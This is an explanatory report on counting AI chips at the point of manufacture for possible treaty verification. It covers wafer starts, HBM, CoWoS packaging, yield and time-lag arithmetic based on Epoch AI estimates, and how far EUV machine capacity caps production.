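# Counting AI chips at the factory: what monitoring of chip fabs, high-bandwidth memory and packaging can reveal

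## What is an AI chip made of, and why count it where it is made?

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models. It is usually a single package containing computing silicon and several stacks of memory side by side, and companies install these packages by the thousand in data centres. Current examples include Nvidia's B200 and B300, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Training a leading AI model takes very large numbers of these chips, so several proposals for limiting or supervising AI development depend on someone knowing how many exist and who has them.

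Production accounting is one way to get the first of those numbers. An inspector or analyst verifies the number of AI chips using records and measurements from the factories that make the chips and their components, including how many silicon wafers went in, how much memory arrived and how many finished packages came out. Outside analysts already make rough estimates this way from company accounts. Using production accounting to police a treaty is still a proposal, and its supporters rely on the fact that a handful of firms perform nearly all the important steps.

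### From blank wafer to accelerator

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Chip factories, called fabs, make chips from wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, 12 inches across for advanced chips. Each blank wafer that enters production is called a wafer start, and the industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month.

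The fab builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, and then etch away or deposit material along that pattern. The finest layers of leading-edge chips need an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints with light of a much shorter wavelength than older tools use. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, according to International Business Times's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). ASML sold only 17 of them in the third quarter, out of 121 lithography machines of all kinds, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Those 17 brought in €4.1 billion, or roughly €240 million each. Memory makers use EUV machines too, so a fab that receives one will not necessarily make more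 AI processors.

Manufacturers label each generation of their process with a "node" name such as 5 nm or 3 nm. These names once referred to the size of a feature on the chip, but today they are closer to model numbers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of computing power, Nvidia's current Blackwell chips use TSMC's 4 nm process, which belongs to the 5 nm family, while Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 use 3 nm.

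When the wafer is complete, technicians test it and a machine cuts it into dies. A die is a rectangle of silicon with a whole circuit on it, and the logic die does the computing. Dies for AI chips are large, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a wafer gives only dozens of usable ones. Some dies fail testing, and yield is the share that pass. The term also applies to packages later in production. Outsiders have to estimate both yields because neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclose the figures for individual chips.

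Analysts commonly credit TSMC with about 90% of the world's advanced-node capacity. Epoch AI uses that figure but cautions that it may include the older 7 nm node, which the big American designers no longer use for their current AI chips, so Epoch uses a range of 85% to 95% for 5 nm and below. The market-research firm TrendForce put TSMC at 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%, as reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That share includes the cheap, mature chips used in televisions and power supplies, so the 90% figure, though uncertain, is the relevant one for AI chips.

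The memory comes from other companies. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory dies that sits next to the logic die and feeds it data at high speed. The memory dies are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and a base die at the bottom of the stack connects them to the logic die. For the newest generation, HBM4, Samsung makes the base die on its own 4 nm process, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). An HBM stack can therefore contain a small piece of advanced logic as well as memory.

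HBM has become the most expensive part of the chip. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it, against 141 on Nvidia's earlier H200. This increase has raised memory's share of an AI chip's component costs from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Their shares of HBM revenue change quickly. For the first quarter of 2026, the research firm Counterpoint put SK hynix at 58% and the other two at 21% each, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029*. One quarter later, it put SK hynix at 50%, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% (the sum exceeds 100 because of rounding), according to Asianet Newsable's *Samsung's HBM market share jumps to 33%*. Prices differ between generations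 of HBM, so a company with a third of the revenue may not have shipped a third of the stacks.

TSMC then joins logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Its version is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The logic die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries short, dense wiring between them. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Epoch AI describes CoWoS capacity as "essentially controlled by TSMC", so one company both makes most of the logic dies and assembles most of the packages. The HBM has to be on hand before packaging can begin, and if a package fails, the good die and good memory already attached to it may go to scrap too. An estimate of how many AI chips a quantity of wafers or memory can produce has to allow for those losses as well as for the dies that failed earlier.

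Final assembly adds the substrate (the board-like base under the package) and power-delivery parts. The finished accelerator then goes through another round of tests. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the accelerators into servers, which go to the data centre.

Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting up the wafer after it leaves the fab, and about eight more for packaging, final assembly and test. Many chips are therefore always between stages. Epoch describes Blackwell chips that had left the fab by the end of a quarter but had not reached packaging, so they had used up logic wafers but no HBM or CoWoS capacity. Two inspectors counting on the same day, one at the fab and one at the packaging plant, would get different totals even if both counted correctly.

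### Two places to count

An inspector can also count chips where they end up. In a data centre the chips are finished and sit in racks, so nobody has to estimate yields, and the inspector can also investigate what they are computing. (The draft treaty discussed below calls this chip-use verification, which its *Article II* defines as methods that give insight into which activities run on particular chips, so as to tell acceptable from prohibited ones.) But the inspector can count only in data centres that have been declared or found. A production count gives the total that left the factories, including any chips that later went into a hidden building, but it doesn't show where they went or what they are doing. The two counts are most useful together, because inspectors need the factory total to know that chips are missing. Suppose the factories made ten million chips over some period and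 inspectors can find nine million. Some of the missing million will be in warehouses or transit, some will have broken, and the owners have to account for the rest.

### The case for counting upstream

Much of the explicit argument for tracking chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose staff believe that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of a 2024 paper by its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommended that governments track chips rather than data centres, because many data centres do not train AI and because narrow bottlenecks in the chip supply chain make it easier to secure.

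To track chips, MIRI lists inspector visits to data centres and on-chip hardware that reports the chip's location, but not a count at the factory. It mentions chip makers only as the companies that would install the hardware. The summary therefore supports the premise of production accounting, that the supply chain is a good point of control, but doesn't describe how to do the accounting.

A draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, covers chip factories. (The two documents are therefore not independent of each other.) Under *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, only member states could own or operate AI chips and chip-making capability that might lead to superhuman AI if left unsupervised. The reasoning about production is in the notes to the treaty's article on monitoring production, on the book's companion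 website, If Anyone Builds It.

The drafters begin with how few companies are involved: Nvidia for design, TSMC for logic, ASML for EUV machines, and "two or three companies" for HBM. They add that most AI chips are made on versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants support. The market shares above support the list of companies, but the list of plants is less stable. Two of the chips already mentioned have moved to 3 nm, Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is to follow, and SK hynix plans to start volume production of HBM at a new site in Indiana in 2029. An inspectorate would have few buildings to watch but would have to keep updating the list. It would also have to cover companies other than the leaders, because TSMC's 90% share leaves 10% to others, and Epoch AI's estimates do not track Chinese designers such as Huawei and Cambricon.

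The drafters also claim that the chain would be "hard to clandestinely replicate", but they offer little argument for this. The best support is the EUV machine, which is expensive and has only one supplier. The evidence for memory is weaker. SK hynix told investors that its lead in production yield and quality could not be copied in a short time, but a market leader has an incentive to say so, and Samsung gained 12 points of market share in the same quarter. However, Samsung has made memory for decades, so its recovery is little evidence of whether a newcomer working in secret could do the same.

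A monitoring scheme also has to avoid interfering with the rest of the electronics industry, so the drafters rely on AI chips being easy to recognise. They acknowledge that manufacturers use the same processes to make smartphone chips, but say that an AI chip has a large amount of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in neural networks. They note that this describes current designs, which will change.

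The claim is plausible for a finished package, but it helps much less at the fab, where no HBM is attached yet and AI wafers go through the same machines as other wafers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 11% or 12% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2025; phones, PCs and networking equipment took much of the rest. The same four companies used over 90% of HBM by value, and between 80% and a little over 90% of CoWoS capacity, depending on which of Epoch's estimates one uses. A count of wafer starts would therefore mix AI chips with many other products, whereas almost everything that passes through an HBM or CoWoS line goes into an AI chip. The proportions will shift as Rubin takes more of the 3 nm capacity, but for now recognisability is mainly a reason to monitor memory and packaging.

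The drafters list a broader set of places to start: HBM production, logic die fabrication, the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly, and key inputs such as EUV machines.

Under the proposed treaty, sales of AI chips between member states would carry a presumption of approval, but sales of chip-making equipment would not, because an AI chip is useful for a few years while a fab keeps producing for many. The worry is that a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry while following the rules, so that a count of its chips would show nothing wrong, and then withdraw.

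If monitoring production and stopping smuggling proved infeasible, the drafters' fallback would be to ban new AI chips altogether. They would rather avoid this, because it would give up the benefits of chips in uses unrelated to developing more powerful AI. Inspectors would also still have to go into the fabs to check that they had closed or were making only other kinds of chip.

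## How is component output converted into a number of chips?

An inspector at a fab or packaging plant counts wafers and memory stacks, then has to work out how many AI chips they amount to. Epoch AI has published a model that links component output to chip numbers for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The arithmetic takes few steps, and most of the difficulty is in estimating yields, which outsiders have to guess, and in working out which quarter's wafers went into which quarter's chips.

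### Three relations

The model works out how much of each component a designer needs in order to end up with a given number of good chips:

- logic wafers = chips × dies per chip ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
- packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM = chips × memory per chip ÷ packaging yield

TSMC also does its CoWoS packaging on 12-inch wafers, each holding several packages. These packaging wafers are separate from the logic wafers. Packaging yield appears in all three relations because when a package fails, its logic dies and memory are lost too. Die yield appears only in the relation for logic wafers.

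Epoch AI's figure for dies per wafer accounts for the number of dies per chip. Writing that number separately helps avoid double-counting a chip like the B200, which has two logic dies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has counted each of these dies as a GPU. According to Epoch's notes on chip sales, the 6 million Blackwell GPUs he reported as shipped were 3 million packages.

TSMC tests dies before packaging them, so it can put two good dies in each two-die chip. At a die yield of 60%, the full 60% are therefore usable. If TSMC paired untested dies at random, only 36% of the pairs would contain two good dies.

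An inspector knows the components and wants the chips, so the relations have to run backwards:

- chips = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip
- chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- chips = HBM × packaging yield ÷ memory per chip

Every chip needs all three components, so the number of new chips can't exceed the smallest of the three estimates, leaving aside stock from earlier periods. If there is enough memory for 20,000 chips but only enough logic for 17,000, the extra memory is either in storage or in chips whose logic came from another fab.

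Epoch AI's method needs an extra step for HBM, because outsiders know the size of the memory market in dollars and have to convert it to gigabytes using a price. For the B200's memory, Epoch AI uses a range of $14 to $17 per gigabyte. A billion dollars therefore buys between 59 and 71 million gigabytes, a spread of about 21% that comes entirely from the price range. An inspector who counted physical stacks would avoid this uncertainty because they wouldn't need to convert from dollars.

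### Working through the B200

The B200 has 192 GB of HBM and two logic dies of about 800 mm² each, which TSMC makes on its 4NP process. It has two dies because neither could be much bigger. A lithography machine exposes at most 26 by 33 mm of the wafer at a time, according to *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum* by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The article's example die measures 25 by 32 mm, or 800 mm², so this section assumes those dimensions for each B200 die.

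Epoch calculates dies per wafer for a wafer 300 mm across, assuming that the outer 3 mm is unusable. That leaves a circle 294 mm wide, which holds 62 to 67 whole dies of 25 by 32 mm, depending on where the grid of dies is centred. The example below uses 64.

Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* gives a similar figure for GB202, the somewhat smaller die in Nvidia's top gaming card, which TSMC makes on the same process. The article used a yield calculator, which gave 68 whole dies per wafer, 47 of them perfect and 21 with a defect.

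Suppose TSMC finishes 1,000 logic wafers for the B200, containing 64,000 dies in total. Epoch uses a die yield between 40% and 70% for the B200, with 60% the most likely value. At 60%, there are 38,400 good dies, enough for 19,200 chips at two dies per chip.

The logic dies also need memory. TechInsights (2025), a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found eight HBM stacks in the B200, each with eight memory dies. From the same teardown, Semiconductor Digest worked out that the B200 has 64 memory dies of 3 GB each, or 24 GB per stack. The 19,200 sets of logic dies therefore need 153,600 stacks, which hold about 3.7 million GB in total.

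The number of packages per wafer depends on their layout. Epoch allots each HBM stack an 11 by 11 mm square. Two logic dies side by side take up 50 by 32 mm, and adding a row of four stacks along each long side brings the total to 50 by 54 mm. With a 1 mm margin all round, 16 of these rectangles fit on a wafer, so the 19,200 packages occupy 1,200 packaging wafers.

Some of these packages will fail. The B200 uses CoWoS-L, a newer version of TSMC's packaging, and Epoch models its yield as between 65% and 95%. At 90%, an illustrative value towards the top of that range, the 1,000 logic wafers produce 17,280 finished chips.

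The table shows how many B200s can be made from 1,000 units of each component. The central column uses a die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 90%, and the outer columns set both yields to the low or high end of Epoch's ranges.

| Component | Low yields | Central | High yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 logic wafers | 8,320 | 17,280 | 21,280 |
| 1,000 packaging wafers | 10,400 | 14,400 | 15,200 |
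| 1,000 HBM stacks | 81 | 113 | 119 |

Cost estimates provide a rough check on the geometry. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts packaging at $1,100 per chip. At $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer, the price in Epoch's components model, this implies about 15 good packages per wafer, against 14.4 in the example. Logic makes up less than 15% of the $6,400 production cost, or less than $960. A logic wafer also costs about $17,000, which implies more than 17 sets of good dies per wafer, against 19.2 in the example. The prices are estimates too, so this mostly shows that the layout has no large errors.

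If the B300's 288 GB come in eight stacks, like the B200's memory, each stack holds 36 GB. A thousand stacks then make the same number of chips whichever model they go into, but a million gigabytes make about 5,200 B200s or 3,500 B300s before packaging losses. An inspector therefore needs to know the mix of products to convert a total in gigabytes, but not to convert a total in stacks, at least for these two models.

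### Which yield matters most?

Epoch gives typical die yields of 50% to 85% for leading-edge designs. The same wafers could therefore make 1.7 times as many chips at the top of the range as at the bottom. Epoch gives packaging yields of 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S, the older packaging process that Google's, AMD's and Amazon's chips use, and that range changes the chip count by only about 4%. For those chips, die yield accounts for nearly all of the yield error in a count that starts from logic wafers.

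The 50–85% range covers many designs, and large dies do worse than small ones because a defect is more likely to land on them. The Tom's Hardware estimate uses a standard formula for this, Murphy's model:

yield = ((1 − e^(−AD)) ÷ AD)²

Here A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Tom's Hardware takes D to be 0.05, based on TSMC's graph for this family of processes. A 1 cm² die would then have a yield of about 95%, and an 8 cm² die like the B200's about 68%.

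So an analyst who knows the design can rule out much of the general range, but the yield is still uncertain because D is uncertain. Epoch's range for the B200 is 40% to 70%, which is as wide in proportion as the range for all designs. Epoch weights the middle more heavily, so 90% of the values it draws fall between about 45% and 66%, still a factor of nearly 1.5. Under Murphy's model, 40% to 70% corresponds to a D of roughly 0.13 down to 0.05. TSMC measures its defects and could tell an inspector. If the inspector knew that D was 0.05 to within 10%, the yield would have to be between 65% and 71%, and the spread in the number of chips would shrink to about 8%. Test records would be better still, since they show directly how many dies passed.

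The number of chips also depends on which dies count as usable. The 21 defective GB202 dies per wafer in the Tom's Hardware estimate do not all go to waste, because Nvidia can switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest. If all 21 were usable in some product, the wafer would supply 68 dies instead of 47. A designer can therefore get more chips from the same wafers by accepting more defects, with no change at the fab.

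For the B200, packaging yield matters as well. SemiAnalysis explains that silicon interposers become harder to handle as packages get larger, which lowers yields. CoWoS-L replaces the interposer with an organic layer that has small silicon bridges embedded in it. According to Epoch, yields started out lower than for CoWoS-S, but a mask change fixed the problem by late 2024. Epoch says yields improved further through 2025, though it still models them below 95–99%. The 65–95% range in its B200 cost estimate gives a 1.46-fold spread in finished chips, about the same as the likely spread from die yield, so the 4% figure would be far too optimistic here.

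Comparing the chip counts from the three components does not reveal an error in the assumed packaging yield, because that yield affects all three counts equally. If the true yield is 80% and the inspector assumes 90%, the logic, packaging and memory counts will all be too high by an eighth and will still agree with each other. The inspector can find the mistake only by counting finished packages or scrap.

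Die yield affects only the count from logic wafers. In the example, 1,000 wafers need 153,600 HBM stacks at 60% yield but only 128,000 at 50%. If the packaging plant keeps little memory in stock, HBM deliveries therefore measure fairly directly how many good dies the fab produced.

### Time lags

Components go into a chip weeks before it is sold. In its methodology, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the chip ships (plausible range 8 to 14). It assumes that packaging begins about 8 weeks before shipment (range 6 to 10) and counts the HBM as used then. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives 12 weeks for logic, and an earlier version of the estimate used 16. These are all approximations from industry sources, and the true lag varies between chips.

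If chips ship steadily through a 13-week quarter, a 10-week lag means that only those shipped in the last three weeks have logic wafers from the same quarter. Epoch therefore assigns 3/13 of the logic, about 23%, to the quarter of shipment and the other 77% to the quarter before. For packaging and memory, it uses a simpler split of one-third and two-thirds.

The assumed lag matters most when shipments change quickly. Suppose a designer ships 400,000 chips in one quarter and 800,000 in the next. With a 10-week lag, we would estimate that the fab finished logic for about 708,000 chips during the first quarter. With a 12-week lag, the estimate would be about 769,000, nearly 9% higher.

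Most of these shifts cancel out over a year, because wafers that move out of one quarter move into a neighbouring one. Only shifts across the start or end of the year change its total. In a growing market, these still cause some error, since more chips move in from the following January than move out to the previous December.

Epoch's results show the same pattern. Its model draws random values for the uncertain inputs 10,000 times to produce a range of estimates. Some draws imply that the four designers used more of a component than the world produced, which is impossible. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch finds that this happens in about 5% of draws for HBM and almost never for packaging. For packaging in the first quarter of 2025 alone, it happens in what Epoch calls "a meaningful share" of draws. A surprising quarterly figure may only mean that some production was counted in the wrong quarter.

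An inspector who counted wafer starts would face a longer lag, because the 10 weeks begin when the wafer is complete and exclude its time in the fab.

### Unfinished and unsold chips

Sales also miss chips that a company has made but not sold. In January 2026, Nvidia's accounts listed $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch attributes 70% to 80% of this stock to data-centre GPUs, going by their share of Nvidia's revenue, and divides by the cost of making each chip. (Accounts record stock at cost, so dividing by the selling price would give far too few chips.)

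For the finished goods, it sets aside about $2.45 billion for some 700,000 older H200s that Reuters had reported in stock. If three-quarters of the remaining value is Blackwell chips, at $6,400 for a B200 and perhaps $1,400 more for a B300 because of its extra memory, that is very roughly 600,000 to 750,000 chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia sold about 890,000 Blackwell chips in the third quarter of 2025, so a count that ignored finished goods could be off by most of a quarter's output.

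Unfinished chips are harder to account for, because not all of them have used memory and packaging yet. Epoch assumes that 70% have reached packaging, with a range of 55% to 82%. It bases this on the time a chip spends at each stage, most of which comes after packaging begins. Its earlier version assumed an even split. No public accounts give the actual share. Epoch also assumes that HBM makes up about half of the GPU share of raw materials, with a range of 30% to 70%.

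This stock falls mostly in the last quarter of 2025, which is another reason to trust the annual figure more. Nvidia's financial year also ends almost four weeks into January, so Epoch probably counts some 2026 production as 2025 production.

Epoch treats the other companies differently. It already had AMD's sales for the first quarter of 2026, which would include most of the chips that were unfinished in December. To avoid counting those twice, it adds only finished chips that remained unsold in March and memory that had not yet gone into a package. Google and Amazon leave their unfinished chips with manufacturing partners, so their own accounts contain no useful figures on these chips. Epoch instead projects both companies' sales for early 2026 and works backwards from those projections. For Google, it projects sales of 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000.

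Finally, a count at the factory would include some chips that never reach a buyer. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of them. Epoch converts this to between 600,000 and 700,000 chips and adds them back, since they had used wafers, memory and packaging.

### From sales to components, and back

Epoch's model starts from chip sales. For Nvidia, Epoch takes reported revenue from AI computing, splits it among products using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each product's revenue by an estimated price. It uses $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200, so a billion dollars of B200 revenue corresponds to about 24,000 to 30,000 chips. The components model then converts chips into wafers and memory with the three relations and compares the result with an estimate of total supply. The residual is the part of that supply that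 known chip production does not account for.

An error in the estimated number of chips causes the same percentage error in the component estimates. In March 2026, after Amazon disclosed its volumes, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a cut in its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. Estimates of the wafers, packaging and memory for Trainium2 would have to fall by the same 44%. This error, which did not come from a mistaken yield, is as large as any in the yields.

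A true production count would run in the other direction, from wafers and memory to chips. Its main errors would come from yields and stocks, while errors in the sales-based count come mostly from prices and the mix of products. Because these errors are largely separate, comparing the two counts is a useful check on both. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* already lists checking Epoch's chip-sales estimates as one purpose of the model.

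But adjusting the yield to settle disagreements would be a mistake, because it can hide missing chips. Suppose the 1,000 logic wafers in the example had a true die yield of 65%, and sales records show 17,280 chips. The wafers should have made 18,720, so 1,440 chips are missing from the records and might be unsold or diverted. An analyst who assumed a 60% yield would get exactly 17,280 and see no gap. Memory records could expose it, because turning the extra dies into finished chips would have required 12,800 more HBM stacks.

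## What do wafer starts and EUV machines reveal?

A count of wafer starts would give inspectors their earliest view of chip production, before anyone has packaged a die or attached memory to it. TSMC does not publish how many wafers it makes at each node, so outside analysts estimate the number of completed wafers from its accounts.

### From revenue to wafers

Each quarter, TSMC reports its wafer revenue and the share that came from each node. Epoch AI divides a node's revenue by an estimated price per wafer to estimate the number of wafers. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, 3 nm wafers brought in 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue, or $8.01 billion. At Epoch's central price of $20,000, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch then divides by TSMC's share of world capacity, 90% in the central case, and gets about 445,000 wafers worldwide.

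The table shows the same calculation for all of 2025. The 5 nm columns include 4 nm.

| Quarter of 2025 | TSMC 3 nm revenue | TSMC 3 nm wafers | TSMC 5 nm revenue | TSMC 5 nm wafers | World total, both nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87bn | 244,000 | $7.74bn | 442,000 | 762,000 |
| Second | $6.03bn | 302,000 | $9.33bn | 533,000 | 927,000 |
| Third | $6.64bn | 332,000 | $10.81bn | 617,000 | 1,055,000 |
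| Fourth | $8.01bn | 400,000 | $10.08bn | 576,000 | 1,085,000 |

The world total for the year is about 3.8 million wafers, up from about 2.5 million in 2024.

The price is the weakest part of this estimate. Epoch puts the price of a 3 nm wafer at $17,000 to $22,000, so the fourth-quarter revenue could represent 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. Epoch's 85–95% range for TSMC's share of world capacity adds a further spread of about 12%. If TSMC rounds each node's share of revenue to the nearest percentage point, the rounding alone could shift the 3 nm count for that quarter by about 7,000 wafers in either direction.

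Epoch's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments are between 4% and 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025. This is fairly good agreement for two outside estimates of a number that TSMC keeps private. Epoch suggests that the difference may come from its use of a fixed price. The true average price probably changes from quarter to quarter, because customers pay different prices depending on their volumes, their contracts and the version of the process they use.

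Revenue can also arrive long after a wafer is started. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Capacity Constraints*, describe how Nvidia ordered wafers for its H100 well before anyone had the capacity to package them. TSMC kept the wafers, almost fully processed, in what the industry calls a die bank. It recognises the revenue only when it finishes the wafers and delivers them. Until then, a customer can accumulate a large stock of AI wafers that a revenue-based estimate misses. A record of wafer starts would include those wafers from the beginning, although inspectors would have to subtract test wafers and any that the fab scrapped.

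### A small share of a large total

Epoch AI's methodology puts the share of leading-edge wafers that went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025 at about 10%, while its separate analysis of supply bottlenecks puts it at about 12%.

The two shares differ mostly because they use different totals for wafer output. Either share works out to roughly 380,000 to 420,000 wafers for the four designers. The analysis with the 12% figure uses Epoch's older 16-week lag for logic, so it compares 2025's chips with the wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025, which it estimates at 3.2 to 3.5 million. The methodology uses a 10-week lag, so its total includes more of the larger output of late 2025.

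If a foundry quietly moved 1% of the world's leading-edge wafers, about 38,000 a year, from phone and PC chips to AI chips, the output of other chips would fall by about 1.1%, but the number of AI wafers would rise by 10%. At the central yields used earlier for the B200, the 38,000 wafers would hold enough logic for about 660,000 finished chips, or about three-quarters of the Blackwell chips that Epoch estimated Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025.

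No outside estimate of total wafers could detect this. For all of 2025, Epoch's and SemiAnalysis's figures for 3 nm differ by about 93,000 wafers, more than twice the number in the example. A 10% error in the world total would be as large as the entire AI share.

According to Epoch's figures, the four designers roughly doubled their use of leading-edge wafers, from about 180,000 in 2024 (about 7.1% of the total) to about 380,000 in 2025 (about 10%). Total output grew by 1.3 million wafers over the same period, so the designers' increase made up only about 15% of the industry's growth. Someone who saw only the total would have had no reason to notice that AI wafers had doubled.

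The 38,000 wafers would still need memory and packaging to become chips. Making B200s from them would take about 5.8 million HBM stacks, which would be much harder to take from other products because few other products use HBM. But a foundry could stockpile the logic dies and wait for the memory.

Non-AI chips also take a shrinking share of wafers at some nodes. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Patel says that Apple took the vast majority of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025 but is moving to 2 nm. His interviewer quoted SemiAnalysis's forecast that Nvidia will have around 70% or more of 3 nm capacity by 2027. If AI chips took 70% of a node's wafers, switching another 1% of the node's wafers to AI chips would raise AI output by only 1.4%. A 3 nm wafer count would then be a much better guide to AI chip output than it was in 2025.

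But the problem is likely to recur at the next node. Patel says 2 nm production is suitable only for mobile chips today and that AI chips will follow later. They will then again start as a small share of a node used mostly for phone processors. Epoch's wafer table covers only the 3 nm and 5 nm families, so anyone using its method would also have to add 2 nm.

### Which design is on the wafer?

Inspectors could avoid most of the background problem if they knew which product was on each wafer. The best evidence of that is the set of masks used to print it. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and the lithography machine uses light to print that pattern on the wafer. According to Patel, a 3 nm wafer has about 70 lithography layers, each with its own mask. A fab can make phone processors and AI processors on the same machines, but each design needs its own masks.

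Inspectors could count the AI wafers separately if they had a record of which mask set the fab used for each wafer. A 1% error in that count would be about 3,800 wafers, or about 66,000 B200s, compared with 660,000 for a 1% error in the total wafer count. The remaining uncertainty would come mostly from die yield.

Someone would have to check that the masks match the product named in the records, and die size offers a rough way to do this. The B200's logic die takes up nearly all of the area that a machine can expose at once, so each exposure prints one die. Phone processors are much smaller, and a fab normally prints several in each exposure. An inspector could tell the two apart by the spacing of the dies on a wafer, without learning anything about their circuits.

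Size alone does not identify an AI chip, though. Nvidia's large gaming die, the GB202, is made with the same 5 nm family of processes as the B200, and the wafers Nvidia stockpiled in 2023 included network switch chips as well as H100s. A designer could also build an AI chip from several small dies. Inspectors would need a list of designs that count as AI chips, and they would have to update it whenever a new design came out.

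### The ceiling set by EUV machines

EUV machines allow a different kind of estimate, because they limit how many wafers a fab could make whatever its records say. Every EUV layer requires at least one pass through a machine, so the annual limit is:

wafers ≤ machines × wafers per hour × operating hours ÷ EUV passes per wafer

Suppose an EUV machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, or about 7,000 hours a year. It would make 1.4 million exposure passes a year. If each wafer needs 20 passes, the machine can handle about 70,000 wafers a year.

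Published figures for the inputs vary. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's current model, the NXE:3800E, processes 230 wafers an hour, and MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* gives 220 to 230, but Patel puts the speed at only about 75. He also says that about 20 of the 70 layers on a 3 nm wafer use EUV and that the machines run about 90% of the time.

| Speed and operating time | Passes per machine per year | 3 nm wafers per machine per year |
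|---|---|---|
| 75 an hour, 90% (Patel) | 590,000 | 30,000 |
| 200 an hour, 80% (round example) | 1,400,000 | 70,000 |
| 230 an hour, 90% (NXE:3800E) | 1,810,000 | 91,000 |
| 260 an hour, 90% (NXE:3800F, due in early 2027) | 2,050,000 | 102,000 |

Patel does not explain why the speed he uses is a third of the rated one, though he mentions that older machines are slower and that he is ignoring recent improvements for simplicity. Layers that need more light also take longer to expose, so real production may never reach the rated speed.

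The lower figure may well be better for forecasting output, but treaty inspectors should use the higher one, because otherwise a fab could exceed its supposed ceiling by running its machines well. Recording devices on the machines could narrow the gap between the two figures by counting actual passes.

Patel also converts machines into computing capacity. Data centres commonly measure their size by the electrical power they draw, and he estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires:

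- about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm
- about 6,000 wafers at 5 nm
- about 170,000 wafers of DRAM

The 3 nm wafers alone need 1.1 million EUV passes, and he puts the total at roughly 2 million. At the machine speed he uses, about 3.5 machines could complete these passes in a year. At ASML's rated speed and the same operating time, it would take 1.1 machines. Published claims about how many gigawatts the world's EUV machines can support are therefore uncertain by about a factor of three because of this one input.

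The gigawatt estimate also implies that memory would use nearly 40% of the EUV passes behind an AI chip. Even if every 5 nm wafer needed as many passes as a 3 nm one, those 6,000 wafers would account for only 120,000 passes. That leaves about 780,000 for the DRAM, or between four and five per DRAM wafer.

### What fits under the ceiling?

Worldwide, EUV capacity is far above what leading-edge logic production uses. Patel puts the number of installed EUV machines at 250 to 300. At Patel's speed, 275 machines could make about 160 million passes a year, and at the rated speed they could make about 500 million. At up to 20 passes each, the 3.8 million leading-edge logic wafers of 2025 would have needed at most 76 million passes. That is less than half of the capacity at Patel's speed and about 15% at the rated speed.

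Much of the rest goes to memory makers. They accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's earnings call, and for 46% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware. These are shares of revenue from all of ASML's lithography machines, so the EUV split may differ. ASML's managers said on the call that memory makers are increasingly replacing several exposures on older machines with a single EUV exposure. Memory's share of EUV work could therefore rise even if the number of memory wafers stays the same.

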